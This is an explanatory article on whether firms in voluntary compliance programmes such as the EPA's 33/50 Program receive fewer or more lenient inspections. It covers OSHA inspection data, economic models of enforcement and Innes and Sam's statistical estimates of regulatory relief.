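# Regulatory relief: do firms in voluntary compliance programmes face fewer or more lenient inspections?

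## What regulatory relief is and how it is measured

Regulatory relief means that a regulator inspects a firm less often or less strictly, or takes fewer enforcement actions against it, because the firm belongs to a voluntary programme. In these programmes, which are run by industry bodies or regulators, firms accept commitments that the law does not require. Researchers have looked for relief mainly in the records of two US agencies, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety law. The question has also recently arisen for AI, with the European Union's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

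Suppose two chemical plants in the same county are the same size, make the same products and have similar accident records, but only one has joined a voluntary programme. An inspector has time to visit only one of them this year. If the inspector chooses the non-member because it has not joined, the member has received regulatory relief. The member has merely benefited from sensible targeting if the inspector chooses the other plant because its boilers are older. The two decisions look the same from outside, and most of the difficulty in this field is in telling them apart.

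### How inspectors choose where to go

Inspectors are scarce. The US Labor Department's inspector general counted 846 OSHA inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The AFL-CIO, a federation of US trade unions, gives a lower federal count of 618. With that many inspectors, OSHA could visit each workplace once every 191 years, compared with once every 84 years in 1991, as EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High* reports. The average is a poor guide to how often OSHA visits a large chemical plant, since the agency aims many of its visits at dangerous work and Congress restricts its visits to small employers in low-hazard industries. But even a hazardous plant is one of many that inspectors have to cover.

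OSHA's *Field Operations Manual* ranks inspections by priority. Imminent danger comes first, then deaths and catastrophes, then complaints and referrals, and finally inspections that OSHA schedules on its own initiative. If they can justify it, area offices may depart from this order, for instance by reserving some staff for a campaign against a particular hazard.

The ranking depends on the distinction between planned and triggered inspections, which is made throughout the research. The regulator schedules planned inspections by its own targeting rule; OSHA calls these "programmed". Triggered inspections follow an event at a particular site, such as an accident, a complaint or a referral from another agency. OSHA also counts return visits to check on earlier violations as triggered. In fiscal year 2025, OSHA carried out 30,273 inspections, of which 13,962, or 46 percent, were planned. Of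 the triggered ones, 6,664 began with a complaint, 6,079 with a referral and 909 with a death or catastrophe. Planned inspections fell by 19 percent from the year before and triggered ones by 7 percent. One would expect roughly this pattern from a shrinking agency that deals with emergencies first, though a change of policy could also produce it.

A regulator has the most room to favour programme members in planned inspections. It can hardly ignore a death because the employer is a member, but it can leave a plant off next year's inspection list without anyone noticing. However, selection for a planned inspection can also depend on a plant's safety record. OSHA picks construction projects at random from a list of active sites, but its main scheme for other workplaces with 20 or more employees uses the injury and illness figures that employers submit. A plant with fewer injuries can therefore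 become less likely to be selected, whether or not it is a member.

### Three kinds of programme

Some programmes are run by an industry. US chemical companies began Responsible Care in response to the gas disaster at Bhopal, India (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). No rule requires government inspectors to treat Responsible Care members differently.

In other programmes, the regulator promises nothing in return. The EPA's 33/50 Program, which asked firms to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, was officially "enforcement neutral", and the agency stated in 1992 that firms that joined would "receive no relief from normal enforcement attention". Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, quote this statement and test whether the EPA kept to it. They suspect that a regulator might benefit from quietly rewarding members, whatever it says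 in public, because the prospect of a reward would lead more firms to join.

A regulator can also write relief into the rules. OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs exempt approved worksites from planned inspections as long as they meet the programme's requirements, but OSHA still inspects those sites after complaints or deaths. Mexico's Clean Industry Program similarly lets firms with a "clean" certificate put off inspections and possible fines.

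An agency may offer different relief in different programmes, and may change what it offers over time. Members of OSHA's Alliance Program, which produces training and guidance with trade associations and unions, get no exemption from inspections. OSHA used to let some employers in its Strategic Partnerships defer planned inspections, but it no longer offers this in new or renewed agreements outside construction.

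What researchers need to establish depends on the kind of programme. Where the rules grant an exemption, relief can be established without statistics, and the open question is whether members deserve it. For Responsible Care or 33/50, researchers first have to show that there was any relief. They also need to explain how an inspector would know who the members are. OSHA has its inspectors check an employer's participation in cooperative programmes before a visit because, according to a later chapter of OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, participation can affect whether the visit goes ahead and how much it covers. But OSHA wants its offices to check only its own programmes and those of its consultation service before scheduling, so inspectors would have to learn some other way who belongs to an industry's programme.

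### What researchers count

Researchers measure regulatory relief by matching inspection records to lists of programme members and comparing members with non-members. According to OSHA's *Inspection Detail Definitions*, the agency records the reason for each visit, whether it covered all or part of the site, the hours spent, the violations cited and the penalty, both as first assessed and as it stands after any settlement.

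In *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, Li and Khanna (2018) use three indicators to study Responsible Care. The broadest is the chance that a plant is inspected for any reason. This matters most to a plant manager, but it is an imprecise test of relief because complaints and accidents can keep the chance high even if the regulator has removed members from its list of planned inspections. A yes-or-no measure for each year also doesn't distinguish one visit from five. Innes and Sam therefore estimate both the chance of at least one visit and the number of visits, using inspections under the Clean Air Act.

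Li and Khanna's main indicator is the probability of a planned inspection relative to the other types. They prefer it because planned inspections are the only type not triggered by a plant's performance at the time. However, the planned share of inspections can fall even when the regulator has granted no relief, because other inspections have increased. For example, a plant with one planned visit and one complaint visit has a planned share of one half. If complaint visits rise to three, the share drops to a quarter.

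Their remaining indicator is the intensity of planned inspections, or how thorough they are. The obvious measures are hours and scope. Scope also matters when comparing types of inspection, because OSHA generally limits a triggered inspection to whatever prompted it. A complaint about one machine leads to an inspection of that machine, unless the inspector sees or hears something that justifies going further. A member that has one fewer planned inspection and one more complaint inspection may therefore get much less scrutiny, even though its recorded total is unchanged. The number of violations cited is harder to interpret as a measure of intensity, because a low count can reflect either a lenient inspector or a well-run plant.

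The last common measure is enforcement actions, which are formal steps against a suspected violator, ranging from notices of violation through administrative orders and civil suits to criminal charges. Innes and Sam count even minor actions, because a notice can turn into a costly legal dispute if the firm does not satisfy the regulator quickly. They record whether a plant faced at least one action in a given year. Enforcement depends partly on inspection, because inspectors find violations to cite, so a fall in actions against members might only reflect a fall in inspections. Innes and Sam therefore account for a plant's earlier inspections when they estimate its chance of an enforcement action.

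### Telling relief from ordinary targeting

Regulators have good reason to inspect some firms more than others. In the simplest economic model of enforcement, inspections are random. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, notes that the model extends easily to an agency that bases the probability of inspection on traits it can observe, such as a firm's size or location. Other observable traits include pollution, injuries and past violations. Members of a voluntary programme may well differ from other firms on all of these traits.

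A little notation makes the definition exact. Write *p*(*x*, *m*) for the chance that a plant gets a planned inspection in a given year, where *x* stands for the plant's traits and record, and *m* is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Targeting is the way *p* changes with *x*. Relief is the difference that membership makes when *x* stays the same:

relief = *p*(*x*, 0) − *p*(*x*, 1)

Joining may also improve *x*. If a firm cuts its emissions under the programme and the regulator visits less often because of this, the drop in visits counts as targeting. Innes and Sam make the same distinction, defining the reward for membership as any fall in inspection and enforcement beyond what lower pollution would bring.

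A simple comparison of members with non-members mixes regulatory relief with selection effects. Suppose a regulator ignores membership and visits 10 percent of clean plants and 30 percent of dirty ones each year. If 80 percent of members are clean but only half of non-members are, the regulator will visit 14 percent of members and 20 percent of non-members. The six-point gap looks like relief, but it arises entirely because members were more likely to be clean before they joined.

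Now suppose that dirty plants are more keen to join, so that 80 percent of members are dirty, and that the regulator cuts each member's chance of a visit by six percentage points. It will then visit 20 percent of members, the same rate as for non-members, so comparing the two rates will show no relief even though members receive it.

Well-run firms and heavily inspected firms both have plausible reasons to join a voluntary programme. A well-run firm already does most of what the programme asks. A firm that inspectors visit constantly has the most to gain from fewer visits, and there is direct evidence that such firms do join. In the two years before 33/50 began, the firms in Innes and Sam's sample that later joined averaged 13.5 inspections across their plants, compared with 2.6 for the firms that stayed out. Some 42 percent of the joiners had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10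 percent of the rest. Much of that gap may reflect size, because the joiners had nearly seven times as many employees on average. *Turning Themselves In*, a study of an EPA programme for firms that report their own violations, similarly finds that facilities were more likely to report if they had recently had an inspection or an enforcement action.

Researchers can account for the fact that firms choose whether to join in several ways. They can control for traits that appear in the data, such as size, industry, emissions and past violations. They can relate this year's inspections to last year's membership, so that they don't mistake a burst of inspections that drove a firm to join for a result of joining. They can also estimate two equations together, one for which firms join and one for which plants get inspected, and check whether the unexplained parts of the two are correlated. If they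 are, some hidden trait probably affects both, and the estimate needs correcting. These methods help a good deal, but they are weaker than assigning membership at random would be. Comparing the same firm before and after it joins can also mislead, because a firm that joins after an unusually high number of inspections would probably have fewer the next year anyway.

Relief and targeting can also overlap, a conceptual difficulty that no statistical method removes. An inspector cannot see everything about a plant, and may treat membership as a clue to the rest. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, describe voluntary programmes as signals by which firms try to show regulators that they are "good types". A regulator that believes the signal and visits members less sees itself as targeting. Under the definition above it is still granting relief, since membership changes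 how it treats two plants with the same visible record. A finding that members get fewer inspections therefore does not show whether the relief is deserved, which depends on whether members really are better in the ways the inspector cannot see. Toffel and Short argue that a signal is reliable only if it is too burdensome to fake, and that joining most government programmes demands very little of a firm. The later version of their study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), examines both whether regulators moved enforcement away from firms that reported their own violations and whether those firms' compliance improved.

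### Joining to forestall new laws

Firms join voluntary programmes for many reasons, such as to attract customers who prefer greener products or to avoid boycotts and lawsuits. They may also join to head off a stricter law, a motive that is particularly easy to confuse with the hope of relief because it too concerns the government.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, model this as a kind of deterrence, in which firms clean up enough voluntarily that consumers do not find it worth the trouble to campaign for regulation. In support, they find that firms cut their toxic releases when the threat of regulation rises, which they measure by the growth in membership of conservation groups. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* reports experiments in which fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and government officials less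 inclined to seek stricter rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

Regulatory relief concerns how a regulator enforces existing law, and it goes to individual members of a programme. Preventing new legislation, another motive for joining, would benefit the whole industry, including firms that stay out. If firms want relief, heavily inspected firms should join first. If they want to prevent legislation, joining should be most common where environmental campaigners are strong, which Innes and Sam measure by Sierra Club members per head in the states where a firm has its plants. A firm can have both motives, and a programme that prevented a new law might still leave its members with as many inspections as before.

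## Economic models of why a regulator might inspect members less

Economists have proposed several reasons why a regulator might inspect programme members less often, even though it then risks missing more violations. In some models members earn the lighter treatment, while in others the regulator is saving money, striking a bargain or doing the industry a favour.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a rule costs a firm *c* a year to obey. An inspector visits during the year with probability *p*, and a firm caught violating pays a fine *F*. If the firm cares only about money, it complies when

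*p* × *F* ≥ *c*

Heyes describes this as a variant of Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which firms treat a fine like any other business cost. Firms differ in their compliance cost, *c*, and only those whose *c* is no higher than the expected fine, *p* × *F*, comply.

A regulator can get the same compliance from many inspections and a small fine or from few inspections and a large one. If *c* is 10, a fine of 50 requires a 20 percent chance of inspection, and a fine of 500 requires only 2 percent. Inspections cost the regulator money, so the large fine would be cheaper, but the law often caps fines. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) reports that many US states limit the penalty for breaking an environmental rule, for example to $5,000 a day. A court also can't collect more than a firm owns, and Heyes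 cites evidence that large US companies have moved their riskiest work into subsidiaries with few assets. Once *F* has reached its limit, the regulator can lower *p* without losing compliance only if something else changes.

### Sorting firms by their record

Winston Harrington's 1988 model sought to explain why American firms complied with pollution rules as often as they did when fines looked far too small to account for it. In Connecticut, for instance, regulators issued notices for about 800 violations in an average year but imposed a penalty in only 21 cases. The average penalty was $221, so fines came to less than $6 per known violation.

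The puzzle is weaker if firms comply less than official figures suggest. Heyes points out that agencies usually record a firm as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. He cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, that only 3 percent of the sources recorded as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. Another early study found that 65 percent of industrial sources violated air pollution limits, but they were in violation only 11 percent of the time. Harrington's model predicts roughly this pattern, in which firms move in and out of compliance.

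In the model, the regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, which it visits rarely and fines lightly, and a strict group, which it visits often and fines heavily. A firm caught violating in the lenient group moves to the strict one. A firm that passes an inspection in the strict group has some chance, *u*, of moving back. Firms in the strict group therefore have reason to comply both to avoid the fine and to return to the lenient group.

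Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives the highest compliance cost at which a firm in the strict group will still comply. For Harrington's scheme it is

*p*₂*F*₂ + *βp*₂*u*(*p*₂*F*₂ − *p*₁*F*₁) / (1 − *β*(1 − *p*₁))

where 1 marks the lenient group, 2 marks the strict group, and *β*, a number below 1, measures how much the firm cares about the next period compared with this one. The term *p*₂*F*₂ is the ordinary expected fine. The rest is the value of a chance to escape, which grows with the gap between the expected fines in the two groups.

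Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students. The lenient group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50, and the strict group a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. The expected fine in the strict group was therefore 150, too low by itself to justify a compliance cost of 200. But if a clean inspection brings a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, and *β* is 0.9 as in the experiment, the formula gives a limit of 352.5, so complying is worthwhile. If the chance of returning is only 10 percent, the limit falls to 172.5 and complying is no longer worthwhile.

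The students responded in the predicted direction, but less sharply. With a compliance cost of 200 and a 90 percent chance of return, people who calculated perfectly would always comply in the strict group and never in the lenient one. The students complied 63 percent of the time in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient one.

So in Harrington's model, the firms that inspectors rarely visit are often the ones breaking the law. With the numbers above, a perfectly calculating firm would spend about 31 percent of its time in the strict group and comply only then. The regulator would average about 29 inspections per 100 periods, and would still get more compliance from them than it would by inspecting at a flat rate. At a flat 29 percent rate with a fine of 300, the expected fine would be under 90 and the firm would never comply. However, Friesen shows that sorting firms this way saves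 nothing if the regulator wants full compliance. Friesen also finds that the cheapest scheme with two groups, where it is feasible, moves firms into the strict group at random and never inspects the lenient group.

Some evidence suggests that regulators sort firms by their record. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study by Eric Helland in which American pulp and paper firms caught in violation faced more frequent inspections for one or two quarters afterwards. This is targeting rather than regulatory relief, and membership of a voluntary programme would matter only if the regulator accepted it in place of a clean inspection. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, argues that the results of Harrington's model depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs.

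### Investments that make compliance cheaper

In John Maxwell and Christopher Decker's (2006) model, a firm can voluntarily invest in something that makes the law cheaper to obey, such as a new process. The regulator sees the investment and decides how often to inspect, and the firm then decides whether to comply. According to Innes and Sam's summary, the investment can make enforcement less likely, and this prospect encourages firms to invest.

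Suppose the fine is 50 and compliance costs 10, so the regulator has to inspect with probability 0.20 to make the firm comply. The firm then installs equipment that cuts its compliance cost to 6. A probability of 0.12 is now enough, since 0.12 × 50 = 6. Across 100 such firms, the regulator gets the same compliance with 12 inspections a year instead of 20.

The firm gains too, because inspections are a nuisance even when they find nothing. Innes and Sam add that inspections and enforcement actions can provoke bad reactions from the media and financial markets. Suppose each visit costs the firm 5. The fall in the inspection rate from 0.20 to 0.12 then saves it 0.4 a year, in addition to the 4 it saves on compliance. The total saving of 4.4 would justify an investment costing 4.2 a year, which the compliance saving alone would not.

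It doesn't matter to society who pockets a fine, however, and this can make the extra investment wasteful.

A firm that expects to pay fines benefits from a lower chance of paying them, but for society a fine only transfers money from the firm to the state. The firm may therefore spend more on winning relief than the relief is worth to society as a whole.

Innes and Sam applied the argument to voluntary programmes. Members of the 33/50 programme had to file a plan for cutting their emissions, and drawing it up might lead to better management and cheaper pollution control. The EPA could then gain by offering members fewer inspections. Innes and Sam tested this explanation on the programme's inspection records.

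A programme might also justify fewer visits by making its members easier to inspect. Heyes describes how firms can make violations harder to detect, for example by adding harmless dummy sections to a plant or buying land to keep monitoring equipment at a distance. Suppose an inspector spots a violation only half the time. With a fine of 50 and a compliance cost of 10, the regulator then has to visit with probability 0.40 to deter violations. If members keep records that raise the chance of detection to 80 percent, the required probability falls to 0.25. In Heyes's own model, more thorough inspections encourage firms to choose plants that are easier to inspect, while more frequent inspections have the opposite effect. Heyes therefore favours fewer but more thorough inspections than earlier models did.

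### What the regulator has to see and promise

Maxwell and Decker's argument requires the regulator to know that compliance has become cheaper for the firm. If the regulator can see the new equipment, inspecting the firm less often is ordinary targeting. It is regulatory relief only if the regulator treats programme membership as a sign of an investment it cannot see. Membership is a much weaker basis for reducing inspections, because a firm can join without investing.

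An investment can also fail. Guo, Parlane and Ryan (2025), in *Regulatory Compliance in the Automobile Industry*, model car makers that first try to develop a technology that complies with emission rules. They may still switch on a cheating device, depending on how the innovation turns out, how the regulator monitors them and how much compliance costs. In the example above, if the investment fails and *c* stays at 10 while *p* falls to 0.12, the expected fine is 6, so the firm does better to violate.

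The regulator also has to keep inspecting. Once firms have good reason to comply, inspections find few violations, and an overstretched agency will be tempted to stop inspecting. If firms foresee this, they have no reason to comply. *Green antitrust conundrum* (2024) examines a similar problem in competition law, where firms seek permission to collude by claiming that they will adopt a greener technology. When the authority finds the claim moderately believable and decides only afterwards whether to investigate, firms sometimes abuse the permission. In some circumstances, society is better off if the authority commits in advance to investigating every case.

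Firms also need some assurance, because they spend the money before they see any relief. In an earlier version of their study, Innes and Sam argue that if regulators can commit, even implicitly, to inspecting less as firms invest more, the promise necessarily improves welfare. Under 33/50, any such promise had to be implicit because the EPA publicly denied offering one.

Without a credible promise from the regulator, a firm might fear that investing will bring stricter treatment. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Flexibility* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2014) considers regulators that have some freedom in how they enforce a rule and do not know each firm's compliance costs. *Self-Regulation and Regulatory Discretion* (Maxwell, 2016) describes the resulting dilemma for a firm with low costs. It can do as little as the rest of the industry and keep its chance of flexible treatment later. Or it can do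 much more, which makes new regulation less likely but reveals its low costs and exposes it to stringent enforcement if regulation comes anyway. In *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, firms that are good at using a cleaner technology exceed the rules to show the government that compliance is cheap.

Firms may even gain by not investing. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Kleit notes that enforcing a new rule can be very costly to society when firms have not made the investments it requires. Theory therefore does not settle whether voluntary effort should lead to more inspections or fewer.

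### Membership as a signal

Suppose the regulator cannot see firms' compliance costs and inspects each member with probability 0.12 and each non-member with probability 0.20. The fine is still 50, and an inspection still costs any firm 5 in disruption. The table shows what three firms would gain by joining if joining were free. The figures are hypothetical.

| Firm | Yearly cost outside the programme | Yearly cost as a member | Gain from joining |
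|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance costs 5; complies either way | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Compliance costs 8; complies outside, violates as a member | 9.0 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Compliance costs 15; violates either way | 11.0 | 6.6 | 4.4 |

The firm that always complies saves only the cost of disruption, 0.08 × 5 = 0.4. The persistent violator saves 0.08 × 55 = 4.4, because each visit it avoids would also have brought a fine. Relief is therefore worth eleven times as much to the violator. The firm with a compliance cost of 8 is also a problem for the regulator, because it stops obeying the law when it joins the programme.

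Charging every firm the same price to join cannot separate persistent violators from firms that always comply. All three firms join if the price is below 0.4. Between 0.4 and 4.4, the firm that always complies stays out but the persistent violator still joins, and above 4.4 no firm joins. Membership separates the two only if joining costs the compliant firm no more than 0.4 and the violator at least 4.4. This is a stricter version of Toffel and Short's point that a reliable signal must be too burdensome to fake.

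Checks by the programme itself could create such a difference in cost. For example, an auditor might cause compliant firms no trouble but report any violation to the regulator, which then fines the firm 50. To cancel out a gain of 4.4, the auditor has to catch a violator with a probability of at least 0.088, compared with the 0.08 that the regulator gave up. The programme has to catch slightly more violators than the missing inspections would have, because violators also gain from avoiding the disruption of an inspection.

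Attracting violators can be useful if the programme examines them. Baker and Malani (2022), in *Compromising Accuracy to Encourage Regulatory Participation*, study voluntary regimes whose main value lies in identifying firms that break the rules. They find that passing some of these firms by mistake can help, because the hope of an undeserved pass persuades violators to submit to scrutiny, which then exposes some of them. A programme that accepts self-certification has no such benefit, since it does not scrutinise anyone.

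### Firms that report their own violations

A regulator can also inspect firms less in exchange for information. In the model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), the regulator does not inspect a violator that reports itself, but the violator always pays a fine equal to the expected fine it would otherwise face. If the fine for violators caught by inspection is 50 and the inspection probability is 0.20, a violator that reports itself pays 10. This leaves the incentive to comply unchanged and gives the regulator fewer firms to check. If 30 firms out of 100 report violations, the regulator inspects 20 percent of the other 70, which is 14 visits instead of 20.

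Stafford (2008), in *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime*, explains that Robert Innes has extended this model. In his extensions, firms that report also clean up the damage, while firms that stay silent clean up only if caught. Reporting also reduces the effort that firms put into avoiding detection.

Stafford adds self-reporting to Harrington's scheme. Firms can report accidental violations, such as spills, but get no credit for reporting deliberate ones. Reporting an accident gives a firm in the strict group another way to return to the lenient one. In Stafford's numerical example, a firm has an 80 percent chance of returning after a report, but only a 20 percent chance after a clean inspection. Some firms then report accidents and give up pollution controls they would otherwise have maintained. Others start both to report and to control their pollution, because a report does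 not help them if an inspector finds a deliberate violation. Both responses occur only within a small range of costs, but many firms could fall in it.

### Capture and short staffing

The regulators in most of these models try to get as much compliance as they can from their budgets. The theory of regulatory capture starts instead from the suspicion that an industry can gain influence over its regulator, which then serves the firms it is supposed to police. Lyon explains in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* that economists are suspicious of voluntary programmes because they expect firms to use state power to raise their rivals' costs, not to volunteer for higher costs of their own. A voluntary programme gives a captured regulator a respectable reason to leave favoured firms alone.

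A regulator may also be lenient without having been captured. In *Regulatory dealing*, Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman model an agency that tolerates violations in one area in exchange for compliance in another. Suppose a firm faces two rules, each of which costs 15 to obey, and the maximum fine for breaking either is 10. Even if the agency catches every violation, the firm will break both rules and pay 20 in fines. If the agency offers to ignore one violation in return for compliance with the other rule, the firm will accept and obey one rule instead of neither, because 15 is less than 20. The same offer reduces compliance by a firm that can obey each rule for less than 10, since that firm would otherwise have obeyed both.

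A shortage of inspectors could also produce relief. Lando and Shavell show that it can be best to inspect some groups more than others even if all of them violate equally often. Their example is a tax authority that audits people whose names begin with A to M more than everyone else. Suppose 100 firms each face the earlier compliance cost of 10 and fine of 50, and the regulator can carry out only 10 inspections. If it spreads them evenly, *p* is 0.10 and nobody complies. If it concentrates them on 50 firms, *p* is 0.20 for those firms and they all comply. The regulator could choose which 50 to leave out by any arbitrary criterion, including programme membership. Members would then receive relief without having earned it, and they would violate.

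Blackman, Lyon and Sisto are more hopeful about weak regulators. In their model of developing countries, voluntary agreements can under certain conditions lead firms to invest more in pollution control and governments to invest more in regulatory capacity.

Since all three explanations predict fewer visits to members, a fall in inspections cannot distinguish them. They differ in what else one should observe:

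| What to observe | Investment has made compliance cheaper | The industry has captured the regulator | The regulator is short of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found when inspectors visit members at random | No more common than before joining | May become more common | May become more common |
| Firms that get fewer visits | Members that invest | Influential firms, including some non-members | Members, whether or not they invest |
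| Response when a member is caught violating | More inspections | Little change | More inspections, if staff are available |
| Effect of hiring more inspectors | Relief continues | Relief continues | Relief shrinks |

Random inspections are more informative than targeted ones, because inspectors who choose plants by their record will find different numbers of violations in different groups simply because of how they chose. Comparing agencies whose budgets change at different times would help to show whether a shortage of staff explains why members are inspected less.

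Evidence on which plants get fewer inspections can be hard to interpret. In *Do Regulators Respond to Voluntary Pollution Control Efforts?*, Decker (2005) found that in two of the four manufacturing industries studied, state regulators made fewer inspections at plants that reported lower toxic releases per unit of output. This is consistent with regulators responding to real improvement. But in pulp and paper, plants that were big employers in their state also received fewer inspections. Either capture or a regulator's concern about local jobs would explain this.

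## Inspection records from the 33/50 pollution programme

The 33/50 Program is a good place to look for regulatory relief because the EPA said participants would get none. The agency launched it in 1991 as its first formal attempt to get firms to cut pollution voluntarily. Its targets were to cut total releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995. The chemicals included benzene, lead, mercury and several industrial solvents.

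In March 1991, the EPA wrote to the 509 companies that released the most, which accounted for over three-quarters of the 1988 total. It wrote to another 4,534 in July. By 1995 it had invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 of them, about 13 percent, had joined. Many large polluters joined, since members accounted for 58.8 percent of the releases in 1990.

The EPA could not enforce the plans that members filed, although more than 82 percent of members set specific targets, according to Innes and Sam. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) point out in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?* that a firm could also drop out without penalty. Members got certificates, a mention in the EPA's reports and some technical help. The publicity was probably not worth much, because even a researcher needed some effort to identify the members.

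The EPA's promise to be "enforcement neutral" also covered firms that stayed out: "a company will receive no special scrutiny if it elects not to participate". The agency's enforcement office had already told staff, in *Enforcement Role in the 33/50 Program (Industrial Toxics Project)* (1991), not to single out non-members for inspection or to audit members' emissions data more than anyone else's.

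Under the same paper, regional offices had to compare the programme's list of facilities with their list of current violators before contacting any plant about 33/50. They also had to consult the federal, state and local staff handling any open case there. This was presumably to avoid inviting a plant to cooperate while another office was preparing to sue it. Through this procedure, enforcement staff could also learn which companies were involved, which they would have needed to know to favour members.

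### How Innes and Sam tested for relief

Innes and Sam studied manufacturing companies that the EPA invited to join the 33/50 programme in 1991 and that appear in Compustat, a database of company accounts. They had usable data on 319 firms with 1,257 plants from 1989 to 1995, or 5,703 plant-years of inspection records. About half of the firms in the sample joined, so it is not typical of the firms invited.

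They estimated four equations, which explain:

- which firms joined in 1991
- how much of the 17 chemicals each firm released each year, weighted by toxicity
- how often inspectors visited each plant
- whether each plant faced an enforcement action that year

The data cover only inspections and enforcement actions under the Clean Air Act. This suits the programme, because roughly 70 percent of the targeted releases, by weight, went into the air, but the data would miss any relief given under water or waste law.

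The pattern of which firms joined fits the idea that they hoped for regulatory relief. A firm that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join than an otherwise similar firm. Firms were also more likely to join if they had been inspected earlier or were liable for sites in Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up toxic waste. Firms that sold directly to consumers were no more likely to join than others, which counts against green marketing as a motive.

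The inspection equation controls for the plant's releases in the previous year, the size and industry of its parent firm, and the plant's earlier violations and enforcement actions. It also controls for local conditions such as unemployment and whether the county met federal air-quality standards. The effect of membership is the remaining difference in inspections between members' and non-members' plants.

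### What the records show

The raw figures already suggest regulatory relief. The table shows the percentage of plants with at least one inspection, or at least one enforcement action, in an average year.

| | Members, 1989–91 | Members, 1992–95 | Non-members, 1989–91 | Non-members, 1992–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 32.3 | 30.2 | 25.4 | 28.2 |
| Faced an enforcement action | 5.2 | 7.5 | 6.1 | 10.6 |

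Before the programme, inspectors were clearly more likely to visit members' plants than non-members', but afterwards the two groups' inspection rates were nearly equal. If the rate for members had risen by 2.8 points, as it did for non-members, it would have reached 35.1 percent, 4.9 points above the actual rate. This difference is only just statistically significant at the 5 percent level. But the test treats each plant-year as independent, even though the same plants appear year after year and many share a parent firm. Enforcement actions became more common in both groups but rose less for members, and the difference was not significant.

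Innes and Sam then estimated the effect of membership in each year of the programme, using one model for the number of inspections and another for the chance of being inspected at all. The figures below are percentage changes, and an asterisk marks those significant at the 5 percent level.

| Year | Number of inspections | Chance of an inspection | Chance of an enforcement action |
|---|---|---|---|
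| 1992 | +2.5 | −0.9 | −31.2* |
| 1993 | −26.3* | −20.9* | −18.5 |
| 1994 | −16.4 | −21.0* | −16.7 |
| 1995 | −37.0* | −26.1* | −44.3* |

By 1995, membership had cut the number of inspections by an estimated 37 percent, the chance of an inspection by 26 percent and the chance of an enforcement action by 44 percent. These are percentages of the average rate, not percentage points. Inspectors visited about 30 in every 100 plants each year, so a 26 percent fall means about 8 fewer plants inspected. About 7 in 100 faced an enforcement action, so a 44 percent fall means about 3 fewer.

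The 1995 figures are cumulative because the model has a separate membership term for each year, which applies from that year until the end of the programme. For the number of inspections, the four coefficients are 0.019, −0.320, 0.106 and −0.271. All four apply by 1995 and add up to −0.466. The model works in logarithms, so a member's expected number of inspections is *e*^−0.466, or about 0.63, times that of a similar non-member, which gives the 37 percent reduction.

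The effects were also largest in 1995. Over the four years, the estimates average about 19 percent fewer inspections, a 17 percent lower chance of an inspection and a 28 percent lower chance of an enforcement action. These averages are probably a better guide than the 1995 figures to how regulators treated a typical member during the programme.

### Separating relief from lower emissions

Membership can also reduce inspections indirectly, if members pollute less. Innes and Sam can separate this effect from relief because their inspection equation includes the plant's releases in the previous year. The 37 percent figure therefore compares members with non-members that had the same releases in that year. In the earlier notation, it is the effect of changing *m* while *x* stays the same.

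The emissions equation estimates how much membership reduced a firm's releases, and the inspection equation estimates how much lower releases reduced inspections. Together, these estimates imply that membership indirectly cut inspections by a further 6.4 percent by 1995. There was no such indirect effect on enforcement actions, which did not depend measurably on releases.

On these figures, relief was much larger than the reward for lower emissions. But *x* includes only what the researchers could measure. If joining led a firm to maintain its equipment better, an inspector might notice and visit less often. The equation would count this drop in visits as relief unless the better maintenance also reduced releases of the 17 chemicals or the plant's recorded violations. The direct effect may therefore include some ordinary targeting. This would fit Maxwell and Decker's model, in which regulators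 inspect less because firms have made compliance cheaper.

### How well the result holds up

The estimate for the number of inspections is the least reliable. In the raw data, average inspections per plant rose by about 0.03 a year in both groups, so members had no advantage. Innes and Sam suggest this is because members were much larger and inspectors in the Clinton years concentrated on larger firms. If so, inspections of members would have risen more than those of non-members had the members not joined.

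This is plausible, but it makes the 37 percent depend heavily on the control variables. The model predicts more visits to plants that release more or belong to bigger firms, and members were bigger and released more. A member that received an ordinary number of visits can therefore appear to have received relief. The estimates for the chance of an inspection depend less on the controls. The raw gap of 4.9 points is about 16 percent of the average inspection rate, close to the model's four-year average of 17 percent.

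If inspectors visited fewer of the members' plants but the average number of inspections per plant did not fall, they must have made more visits to some of the plants they did inspect. Relief of this kind would help plants that would otherwise have had one routine visit, but would do little for plants that inspectors kept returning to. The data do not separate planned from triggered visits, so they cannot show whether inspectors cut routine visits.

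The estimates also vary from year to year. The reduction in the number of inspections is 26 percent in 1993, 16 percent in 1994 and 37 percent in 1995, and the effect on enforcement is significant only in the first and last years. A consistent policy of leniency would probably produce a smoother pattern, although estimates this noisy could look uneven even under a steady policy.

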